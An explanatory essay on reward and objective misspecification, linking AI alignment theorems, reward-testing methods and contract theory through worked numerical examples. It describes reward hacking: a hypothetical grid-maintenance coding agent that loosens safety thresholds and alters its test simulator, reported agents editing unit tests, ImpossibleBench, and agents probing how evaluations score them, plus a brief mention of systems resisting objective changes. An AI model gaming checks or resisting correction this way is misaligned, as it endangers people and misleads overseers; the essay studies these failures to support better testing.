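The bank also needs people to review some cases on which the models agree. If analysts check 200 random payments each month, they are almost certain to see a new kind of case that makes up 3% of payments, but each month they have only an 18% chance of seeing one that makes up 0.1%. Customer complaints may reveal a rare problem sooner.

New kinds of cases are likely to keep appearing, partly because people adapt to the system. As Prat points out, fraudsters and university applicants change their behaviour in response to the algorithm that assesses them, and no data exist on how people will respond to an algorithm that isn't yet in use. If a bank gets better at blocking stolen cards, thieves have more reason to persuade customers to make the payments themselves.

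## Testing an objective and estimating what it leaves out

An objective will probably leave something out, whether people write it by hand or a model learns it from their judgements. Even a small omission can do a lot of harm, because a system will give up any amount of what was left out for a slight gain in what the objective measures.

### Why an omission can cost so much

Suppose a specialist at a hospital works ten hours a day, and a scheduling system divides the time between new patients (a hours) and follow-up visits (b hours). The hospital values both, and the true value of a day is ln a + ln b, so each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before. But the system's objective counts only new patients.

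| Hours on new patients | Hours on follow-up | True value of the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the system starts with two hours on new patients, giving them more time helps at first. The best split is five hours each. Beyond eight hours on new patients, the day is worth less than it was at the start, although the system's own score has risen throughout.

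*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general problem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The objective covers fewer than L of them and rises with each one it covers. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The system raises its score to the maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum.

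They prove that every such objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any level you care to name, under two conditions:

- **Extremes are impossible or bad:** for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
- **Something omitted can fall far enough:** at least one attribute missing from the objective has a sufficiently low minimum.

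Neither condition always holds. If the true value of the day were a + b, moving an hour from one group of patients to the other would not change that value, so the omission would be harmless. If a hospital rule guaranteed three hours of follow-up, the system would stop at seven hours on new patients, and the day would be worth 3.04, more than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective covers only two of these. Whichever two they choose, users and designers together eventually end up worse off than before the system started.

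The theorem is about systems that pursue an objective to the limit. A scheduler that someone switches off at five hours does only good.

### Limiting impact and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, limiting the system's impact by making it leave every attribute outside its objective unchanged. Any rise in the score is then a real improvement. In the hospital, though, keeping follow-up at eight hours leaves no time to reallocate, so the system can do nothing. Limiting impact would help if an hour were going unused. With two hours on new patients and seven on follow-up, the system could give the spare hour to new patients and raise the value of the day from 2.64 to 3.04. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave an attribute unchanged when nobody has listed it.

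The other remedy is to update the objective at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee progress, because between updates the system might sacrifice most of the follow-up visits for a few extra minutes with new patients. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system wastes nothing, so it cuts follow-up only to free time for new patients. The person can then make steady progress by including in each new objective the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is the utility added by a little more of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses.

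Here the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. They start at 0.5 for new patients and 0.125 for follow-up, so counting new patients is right at first. They become equal at five hours, when the hospital should stop the system.

The timing of reviews matters too. If the system moves one hour to new patients each day, a manager who checks after three days will see the split at its best. After a week, new patients are getting nine hours and the day is worth less than it was at the start.

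Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome. At each review, the person writes an objective that covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. Suppose the specialist divides twelve hours among three activities, starting with 1, 3 and 8 hours, and the value is again the sum of the logarithms. Trading hours between the first and third gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5. Trading between the first and second then gives 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5, and further rounds approach the ideal of 4 hours each. The person never has to write a complete objective, but does need a nearly complete list of attributes to identify the most and least sensitive ones at each review.

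### When an objective contains too little information

An objective can also fail without leaving out an attribute, if it describes what people want too roughly. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, published in March 2026, Marklund and colleagues study objectives that score outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them, which they call consequentialist. (An objective that rewards a system for imitating people scores the actions instead.) They compare performance with two baselines:

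- **Contemporary value:** the best average result of a policy that someone picks knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value:** the best average result when a very capable system maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. This robot might rearrange the world to match an arbitrary pattern.

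True rewards range from −1 to 1. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and count any average performance below that threshold as catastrophic.

Their main result is that a very capable system can stay above the threshold only if its reward function contains at least

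(1/p) × D(V†, q)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest. The primordial value plus half its standard deviation gives q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are.

If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in 1,000, the designer must supply about 4,000 bits, or 4,000 choices between two options at one bit each. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits. A person who made one choice every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than 1,200 years to make that many.

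Marklund and colleagues expect p to be tiny because an outcome in their model is an entire future history, and any particular history is very unlikely to be possible. The designer therefore has to identify a huge number of acceptable alternatives.

The theorem assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is possible, and that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. The second assumption is very strong, because it implies that a system that learned one blackout was bad would know nothing more about whether the next would be bad.

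Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p stays just as small if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. But suppose "the power stays on and nobody touches the safety settings" is a single group that a capable system could reach half the time, and no group is easier to reach. The minimum then falls to about 8 bits. Eight bits might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer give much reason to expect a catastrophe. Its warning therefore depends on the assumption that safe outcomes do not come in large, reachable groups.

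The two theorems suggest different repairs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective is right about every attribute it includes, so adding the missing attributes solves the problem. In the later model, the objective may include every attribute and still be wrong about too many outcomes, so fixing each failure as it appears leaves most of the others. The later theorem does not assume that resources are limited. Its conclusion is milder in that it concerns an average over possible worlds and preferences, while the earlier one applies to every run of the system.

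Both papers recommend updating the objective while the system runs, although Marklund and colleagues don't analyse this mathematically. They do prove that limiting the system's capabilities can work. Their result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is that some reward function and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than the contemporary value, however little information the designer supplies, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The law doesn't specify the right level, so the designer has to look for it by testing.

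### Compare pairs of outcomes

The easiest test requires no trained system. Engineers describe two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way, calculate the score of each, and check that the better one scores higher.

Knox and colleagues compared how reward functions published for self-driving cars between 2017 and 2020 scored two outcomes. In one, the car drove well until it crashed halfway to its destination. In the other, it stayed parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher score.

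Designers can easily write a reward function that accidentally scores crashing above staying parked. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 4 = 1, while staying parked scores 0.

If the reward ranks two outcomes in the wrong order, it has a flaw, which is serious when people strongly prefer one outcome to the other. A correct order is much weaker evidence that the reward is right, because the reward could still give the two outcomes values that are far too close.

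### Calculate the trade-off

A reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash ranks the three outcomes correctly. But if nine trips in ten succeed and one ends in a crash, driving averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is still higher than the score for staying parked.

To find the risk at which the two are equal, let p be the chance of success:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

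This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is 55 km of driving per crash. Most people would immediately reject that crash rate, although they might have found a penalty of −50 reasonable.

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published driving rewards. Even under the strictest, driving would have been acceptable for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. These figures describe early research, including one project set in a racing video game, and don't show how safe cars on the road are today.

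Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. If people want at least a million kilometres per crash and a successful 10 km trip is worth 10, the score for a crash has to be about −1,000,000.

Such a large penalty may make the system hard to train, because a beginner that crashes often will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or using a small penalty early in training and raising it to the full amount as the driving improves. The smaller penalty is only a temporary training aid, so the objective still reflects the risk that people accept.

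The bank can do the same with its original payoff table, which treats one missed fraud as equivalent to about eight wrongly refused customers (100/12). A manager who has no opinion on whether −10 is the right number may well have an opinion on whether that ratio is right.

### Measure agreement over many pairs

A few pairs can expose a serious flaw, but they can't show which of two drafts is better overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this purpose, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a record of what the system did from start to finish. An expert compares many pairs of trajectories, and the engineers check how the reward ranks the same pairs. The coefficient is

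(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the expert and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the expert. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose an expert has a preference in each of 20 pairs. The reward function ranks 15 pairs the same way as the expert, ranks 3 the opposite way, and gives both options equal scores in the other 2. The coefficient is 12/√(20 × 18), or 0.63.

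Some earlier measures needed a correct reward to compare with, which designers rarely have, and others gave only a yes-or-no answer. The coefficient stays the same if engineers multiply the reward by a positive number or add potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories start from the same situations. This is useful because neither change affects what the system ought to do.

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners used the coefficient while choosing between rewards for the grid with food and water. According to Muslimani and colleagues, it raised the practitioners' rate of choosing a reward that produced good behaviour by 41%.

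*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports another 11-person study with a harder task, in which practitioners chose eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the scores their weights gave to 15 pairs of video clips, and which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Six people also saw the coefficient. Systems trained on their final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for systems trained on the other five people's rewards.

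The groups were very small. The standard error for the group of five was 0.20, about the largest possible with an average of 20%, so one of the five must have written a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four wrote rewards that nearly always failed. One more success in that group would have halved the gap. Tuning by hand was slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 changes to the weights, compared with 50 without it.

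Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can use to learn a reward from the expert's choices. Engineers who do this need to hold back some pairs for testing, because a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence of a high score on others.

The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a reward that orders 99 unimportant pairs correctly but ranks a crash above staying parked still scores 0.98. Engineers should therefore keep a separate list of pairs that the reward must rank correctly, whatever its overall score.

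The choice of trajectories also matters, because an expert can usually compare only a small share of the possible pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported agreement scores for EARS as alignment coefficients over 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs, but a hidden reward rather than an expert supplied the correct ranking.

### Raise the optimisation pressure in stages

The tests so far have used outcomes that people thought of or recorded, but a trained system may find others. Engineers can look for these by gradually increasing optimisation pressure, for example by training for longer or relaxing a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting behaviour. At each stage they compare the score under the stated objective with an independent measure of what they want.

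Marklund and colleagues represent the pressure by a number λ. The probability of each behaviour is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(λ × stated reward). At λ = 0 the system behaves as it did before training, and as λ rises it increasingly favours the behaviours with the highest stated reward.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds.

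Suppose the agent has three possible behaviours:

| Behaviour | Starting chance | Stated reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Fix faulty code | 9.9% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loosen the thresholds | 0.1% | 1 | −1 |

As the pressure rises, the averages change as follows:

| λ | Chance of loosening the thresholds | Stated reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
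| 0 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | −0.95 |

Training helps up to a point, as Goldilocks' Law suggests. The stated reward never falls, so it gives no hint of when to stop.

The company can't observe the true reward, but it could record how often power lines overheat, with meters that the agent can't alter. The simulation tests wouldn't work as an independent measure because they are part of the objective, and in the example the agent modifies the simulator to keep passing them.

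When the two measures diverge, the engineers need to know whether the objective or the training is at fault. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a record of the bad behaviour and editing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original scores higher than the edited version, the objective rewards the bad behaviour. Otherwise, the system has probably not learned well enough.

Few of the driving papers made this easy to check. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported how well the trained cars scored on their own reward. In one of the eight, the researchers noted that their racing car did not take the best line because it always steered towards the centre of the track, which their reward encouraged.

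### Reward hacking in recent systems

Loosening the safety thresholds would be reward hacking, or scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Marklund and colleagues say that most examples in earlier research were harmless and that designers could usually fix them. A mild case from 2026 is the robot that delivered a parcel by leaning on the parcel with its torso.

Coding agents provide clearer evidence. Engineers often judge code by running unit tests, small programs that check whether it gives the right results. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that changed the tests to improve their scores. In *ImpossibleBench*, which they also cite, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave language models tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by disregarding the instructions, so every pass was a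 sign of reward hacking. Engineers can add such tasks to their own tests and stop agents from editing the files that determine their score.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation scored them.

These cases show that reward hacking happens in capable systems, but they come from evaluations, some of which researchers designed to provoke it. They don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

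### Failures that tests can miss

If an agent completes 1,000 random test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 30 failures in 10,000 runs. This estimate assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work.

Comparisons also can't reveal an aim that is missing from both the objective and the descriptions people see. If hospital managers compare schedules seeing only the number of new patients and how long they wait, the scheduling system's objective could have a perfect alignment coefficient while follow-up visits disappear. Fuller descriptions and asking people outside the design team would help. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with an interest in a self-driving car's objective.

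An agent that can find out how a test works might do well on the test without doing well at the job. Engineers can keep part of the scoring secret, but they may not know what the agent has worked out.

Finally, a result at one level of optimisation pressure may not hold at a higher one. At λ = 0, the grid company would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the agent loosen the thresholds even once in 100 runs, but at λ = 20 the agent would loosen them in almost every run. The company would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever it trained the agent further or replaced it with a more capable one, even if the objective stayed the same.

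## What contract theory says about setting another's objective

An employer who pays a bonus is setting an objective for the worker. The employer is the principal, whose interests the work should serve, and the worker is the agent. Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies what a principal should pay for when it can't observe or describe everything it wants. Some of its results apply directly to automated systems, but others depend on human traits, such as fatigue, that have no obvious counterpart in a machine.

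### Paying for the wrong thing

Suppose a garage employs a mechanic who puts effort a into repairs and effort b into honest diagnosis. The garage gains 3a + 4b. The effort costs the mechanic (a² + b²)/2, so each extra unit of either is harder than the last. The garage can't measure its full gain, but it can count completed repairs, which total 5a. It pays the mechanic a salary plus a bonus of w per repair.

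The mechanic puts no effort into diagnosis, which earns nothing, and sets a = 5w, the point where the bonus for a little more effort just covers its cost. The garage has to offer a salary that makes the job worth taking, so in the end it bears the cost of the effort. That leaves a surplus of

3(5w) − (5w)²/2 = 15w − 12.5w²

This reaches its maximum of 4.5 when w = 0.6. A bonus of 1 per repair would reduce it to 2.5, because the mechanic would work too hard at the wrong thing.

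Now suppose the garage pays for a customer score equal to a + b. The score is crude, because it treats repairs and diagnosis as equally valuable, but it works much better:

| What the garage pays for | Best weight | Effort on repairs | Effort on diagnosis | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed repairs, 5a | 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Customer score, a + b | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| True value, 3a + 4b | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12.5 |

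George Baker analysed distorted measures of this kind in 1992, and published a version with straight-line payoffs like these in 2002. How well such a measure works as a basis for pay depends on whether the agent's actions change it in roughly the same proportions as they change the true value. A measure can follow profit closely from month to month, perhaps because both depend on how many cars are on the road, and still be a bad basis for pay if the mechanic can raise it without helping the business. The garage example comes from a 1994 paper by Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in which mechanics paid for completed repairs mislead customers about what needs repairing.

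Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that the best bonus can be zero. Suppose a teacher will work eight hours for a fixed salary and is happy to split them between test preparation and creative problem-solving however the school asks. The two are equally tiring, and the value to pupils is the product of the hours spent on each, so four hours of each gives 16. If the school pays even a small bonus for test scores, which are easy to measure, the teacher has a reason to move every hour to test preparation, and the value falls to zero.

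### What restrains a machine

The garage can limit the damage by lowering the bonus, because the mechanic finds extra effort increasingly hard. This may not be true of a machine. If a system maximises 5a, multiplying the objective by 0.6 doesn't change what it does.

Suppose the only limit on the system is its computing time, so that a² + b² can't exceed 25. If its objective is the repair count, at any positive weight, it chooses a = 5 and b = 0, which is worth 15 to the garage out of a possible 25. If its objective is the customer score, it chooses about 3.54 of each, which is worth 24.7. Choosing a better measure helps with a machine as it does with a person, but lowering the weight on a single bad measure doesn't change what the machine does.

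Lowering the weight on one term helps when the objective has several terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car whose designers can easily reward speed but cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. They suggest that the designers may have to reward speed less strongly than they could.

Suppose a is now progress and b is courtesy, with true value 3a + 4b and the same limit on computing time. The sensors register courtesy at only a tenth of its real level, so the car maximises 3a + 0.4b and puts nearly all its computing time into progress, for a true value of 17.5. Cutting the weight on progress from 3 to 0.3 restores the ratio of 3 to 4 and raises the true value to 25.

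Engineers can also create something like a rising cost of effort by penalising a system for moving away from its starting behaviour. Suppose a starts out normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In Marklund and colleagues' model, rewarding 5a with optimisation pressure λ moves the average of a to 5λ, just as the bonus w moved the mechanic to 5w. The garage could work out where to stop because the mechanic's effort was a real cost. The penalty on the system imposes no real cost on anyone, so engineers have no reason to stop at 0.6 and have to find the right pressure by testing.

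### Narrow missions, fuzzy missions and ownership

Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999) studied leaders, such as the heads of government agencies, who work hard to show that they are able. Others judge each leader by a set of results, called the leader's mission. Prat explains that a "fuzzy" mission with many measures is closer to what the organisation wants than a mission with one simple measure, but gives the leader a weaker incentive to perform well. One reason is that a good result on one of a dozen loosely defined goals is weak evidence of ability, so working for it earns the leader less credit.

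Prat applies this to university admissions. A university could ask its admissions leaders to select students who will get high grades, and could easily check whether they had. It could instead ask them to further its long-term reputation. That objective is closer to the university's real aim, but it is hard to assess and gives admissions leaders little reason to adopt better prediction tools. Prat suggests that as AI gets cheaper, universities and other organisations should move towards rewarding judgement rather than prediction.

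A machine has no career concerns, so a broad objective won't reduce its effort, though it does give people more weights to set and more behaviour to test. Career concerns can still lead the people who set the objective to narrow it. An admissions director whose performance review depends on students' grades will probably tell the system to select for grades, even if the system could handle a broader aim.

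The garage could give the mechanic the broadest possible mission by selling them the business for up to 12.5. The mechanic would then keep the whole 3a + 4b and choose a = 3 and b = 4 without a bonus. This works if the mechanic can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving a robot the true human utility function with selling the firm. They ask whether a system that tags photos on a social network should also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and avoidance of bad publicity. Google's tagging system had given a grossly offensive label to photos of Black people, and they think this probably hurt the company in all these respects.

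A human owner receives the profit without anyone having to specify its sources, but a machine's designer would have to choose which returns to include and how to weight them. These returns also arrive late and depend on thousands of other decisions. A tagging system that caused a scandal could learn from it only afterwards, and would still need some way to tell which label was responsible.

### Foreseeable but not foreseen

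Contracts also fail when something happens that they don't cover. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), which Agrawal and colleagues quote, Tirole argues that a contingency can be foreseeable without anyone having foreseen it. Everyone knows the price of oil can rise, but the parties to a contract may not think of it and so may not link their price to the price of oil. They usually start from a standard design, suspect something could go wrong, and decide how much effort to spend finding out what.

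The parties to a contract can also spend too much on thinking through contingencies. Suppose a haulier agrees to a fixed price for a year, and there is a 5% chance that oil prices will jump, costing the haulier 40 and saving the customer 40. If neither side minds risk, whoever works out how to shift the oil-price risk gains 2 on average. If working it out costs 1, each side has a reason to do it, although together they lose 1. In Tirole's model, the parties may therefore deliberately leave some contingencies out of the contract to discourage this kind of thinking.

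That reason for leaving gaps mostly disappears when a designer writes an objective for a machine. If the designer of a delivery robot realises that floors may be wet, no counterparty loses by it, and the designer only has to decide whether the accidents avoided are worth the time. The problem returns when one company buys a system from another, because a seller who knows of a gap in the objective may keep quiet about it to protect the price.

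Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set out the parallels more fully:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
| --- | --- |
| The parties can't think of everything | The designer misses a side effect |
| Thinking and drafting are expensive | Engineering is expensive |
| A court couldn't verify the term | No known method can learn the reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
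| The parties expect a court to settle it | The designer expects a third party to settle it |
| A party stays silent for strategic reasons | The designer hides information from the system to help it generalise, or an advanced system hides information to keep its current reward |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that designers should expect routine gaps in the reward function and look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

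The parallel is closest in the first two rows. Renegotiation is quite different, because a worker has to agree to a new contract and can demand something in return, while a designer can normally just overwrite the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to "buy out" a system powerful enough to resist a change to its objective, but they call this part of their analysis speculative.

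### Can law and custom fill the gaps?

People manage with incomplete contracts because the agreement includes more than the written terms. Suppose a woman is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it. If she broke it, she might lose her job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such obligations implied terms. Courts supply some and custom supplies others, and both parties can work out roughly what they are. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need outside norms to fill the gaps in a reward function. They think the robot should learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, because having engineers program the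 norms themselves would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

Suppose going round the vase lowers the robot's reward by 2, and the robot predicts a 90% chance that people would condemn it for breaking the vase. The robot should go round, and it will if 0.9 times the penalty for condemned actions is more than 2, which requires a penalty above about 2.2. Now suppose the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, so the delay lowers the reward by 50 and the chance of condemnation drops to 5%. The robot should now knock the vase over, and it will if the penalty is below 1,000. Any penalty between about 2.2 and 1,000 gives the right answer in both cases, so the designer needs only a rough figure.

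The case is harder if the vase is sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. If the delay still reduces the reward by 50 and the chance of condemnation is 50%, the robot goes round only if the penalty for condemnation is above 100. Even with more accurate predictions of people's disapproval, the designer has to decide how much that disapproval should count against the patients' health.

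The prediction has become much easier since 2018, because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about law and manners. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to these models and points out some weaknesses. The models mostly reflect Western values, so a model might suggest going to a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is banned. Norms also change, and a model trained mainly on text from before the pandemic might still treat working from home as unprofessional.

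The second half of the proposal, giving the prediction enough weight in the system's decisions, is less certain to work. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models had clear instructions but still followed the tests that determined their score. A system can have enough information to predict what people would object to and still do it if its training gives their objections too little weight.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that outside penalties such as damages are hard to apply to a machine, and suggest that engineers instead imitate guilt by giving the system a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. But the law can also penalize the machine's owner. A company that has to pay for broken vases has a reason to include a penalty for breaking them in the reward, though it can do so only if someone there anticipates the problem.

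### Should the buyer or the seller judge?

Agrawal and colleagues expect better prediction to make contracts more complete, because the parties have more reason to work out what to do in a state if they will be able to recognise it. They also expect more work to depend on human judgement, which the parties can't write into a contract. That would favour subjective performance reviews and long-term relationships over bonuses for measured results.

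They then ask who should do the judging when one firm buys a service from another. A contract can cover the frequent states, which have known answers, and the unpredictable ones, which get a default. For the states in between, the buyer can pay a fixed price, but then the seller has no reason to judge and applies the default. The buyer can instead reimburse the seller's costs (a "cost-plus" contract), or do the work in-house, which is more expensive in the model.

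Suppose there are 100 equally likely states, 20 of them in between. For the slow thinker from earlier, judging an in-between state yields 7.61 and the default yields 7, so judgement adds 0.61 per in-between state. Suppose also that judgement costs the seller 5 in total and the buyer 8. The last two columns show the gain over a fixed-price contract.

| | In-between states | Seller judges (cost-plus) | Buyer judges in-house |
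| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To begin with | 20 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| The machine learns to identify 5 more states | 25 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Engineers instead program 10 of the original 20 | 10 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

Doing the work in-house becomes more attractive when the machine identifies more states, and less attractive when engineers program more of them. Agrawal and colleagues derive the same result but reverse it in their closing summary, where in-house work increases when programming advances and decreases when only prediction does.

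The conflict may arise because the derivation and the summary compare in-house work with different contracts. The derivation fits a comparison with the fixed-price contract. The summary's explanation, that in-house judgement is more expensive, matters in a comparison with cost-plus. In the table, in-house work is always 3 worse than cost-plus. If the buyer and seller could also choose how carefully to judge, that gap would widen as more states needed judgement. The chapter doesn't separate the two comparisons, so neither prediction is safe to quote without naming the contract that in-house work is compared with.

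The only evidence it cites supports the derivation. Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found in 2009 that airlines are more likely to own their regional partners where bad weather often disrupts the schedule. Such disruption presumably creates more decisions that nobody can write down beforehand.

The assumption that sellers judge more cheaply is also doubtful when the judgement is about payoffs. A software company may know more than a bank about fraud, but the bank probably knows more about what it loses when it embarrasses a good customer. If the bank's judgement costs 4 instead of 8, working in-house is the best choice in all three rows.

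### Giving an agent an objective that isn't your own

When other people react to the agent's objective, the principal may do better by deliberately giving the agent an objective that differs from the principal's own. In the cases discussed so far, any such difference has been a loss.

John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) showed this for competing firms. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit and earns 16.

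Now suppose the first owner publicly commits to paying the manager as if every unit sold brought in an extra 3. The manager expands to 6 units. The rival, which still maximises profit, cuts back to 3 because the market is more crowded. The margin falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The first owner earns more profit by rewarding the manager for sales as well as profit than by rewarding profit alone.

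The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both set it at 2.4 per unit. Each firm then sells 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52, well below the original 16. Neither owner gains by dropping the bonus alone, because a firm that went back to rewarding only profit would earn 10.24. Customers benefit because they get more units at a lower price.

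Whether owners reward or discourage sales depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners prefer to discourage sales, because a manager who is known to keep prices high encourages the rival to do the same.

All of this requires the rival to see the objective and believe it will last. A company could publish its pricing software's objective more easily than a manager's contract, but it could also change the software overnight, so rivals might not believe the objective will last.

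Kenneth Rogoff (1985) made a similar argument about central banks. Suppose the public dislikes inflation and wants employment to be 2 points above the level the economy can sustain. The public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the shortfall from that employment target. Surprise inflation raises employment, but people learn to expect the central bank's usual rate of inflation. A central banker who shares the public's objective therefore produces average inflation of 2% and no extra employment.

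The public is better off with a "conservative" central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Under the table's assumptions, random shocks also affect employment, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Banker's weight on inflation, relative to the public's | Average inflation | Public's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.67% | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 8.0 |

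The third banker goes too far, because a banker who cares only about inflation does nothing to soften the shocks.

A bank could use the same reasoning for its fraud system. If thieves avoid banks that are known to be strict, the bank might gain by setting the penalty for a missed fraud above 100, even though a fraud still costs only 100. But if every bank did this, thieves would have fewer lenient banks to move to, and honest customers everywhere would have more payments refused. The bank would also have to estimate how thieves would respond.

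### Exaggerating to a biased assistant

A user may also misstate an objective to correct for a bias that someone else built into the system. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model a user who asks an AI agent to write an email. The user describes how much they value humour and professionalism, and the agent picks the email that scores highest on that description after subtracting a penalty that its developer put on humour.

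Suppose the user's true weights are 0.79 for humour and 0.61 for professionalism (the squares of the weights always add up to 1), and the agent can write only a purely funny email or a purely professional one. The funny email has a penalty of 0.2, so it scores 0.59 against 0.61 for the professional one, and the agent writes the professional email if the user reports their weights honestly. The user can get the funny email, which they prefer, by claiming a weight above 0.8 on humour.

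Now suppose the agent can also write two other emails that the user doesn't know are possible. One is two-thirds professional and two-thirds funny, with a penalty of 0.25. The other is fully professional and half funny, with a penalty of 0.35.

| Stated weight on humour | Email the agent picks | True value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 | Fully professional, half funny | 1.01 |
| 0.79 (honest) | Fairly good on both | 0.94 |
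| 0.90 | Purely funny | 0.79 |

The exaggeration that helped earlier now produces the worst result in the table. The user would get the best email only by understating their taste for humour, with a stated weight between about 0.70 and 0.74.

Immorlica and colleagues note that a user who knew the penalties and options, and could state any preference at all, could cancel the penalties by adding them back. That would defeat the developer's purpose, which is a problem if the penalties exist to prevent harm. Publishing the penalties helps honest users describe what they want, but it also makes the penalties easier to cancel.

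### Incentives for AI agents

Several papers from 2026 treat AI agents as workers who respond to incentives. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) suppose an agent maximises its payment minus the cost of its computing. They argue that paying per token, the unit of text that AI companies usually charge for, encourages long-winded answers, while a flat subscription encourages answers that take little computing. They would rather users paid for results.

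In an experiment by Saig and colleagues, a provider secretly chooses among three language models, and the user wants the best and most expensive one. The user can see the length of an answer for free, or pay to have another model check its quality. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, and $0.47 for a short answer that passes a check. This leaves the user 14% better off than the best contract based only on length.

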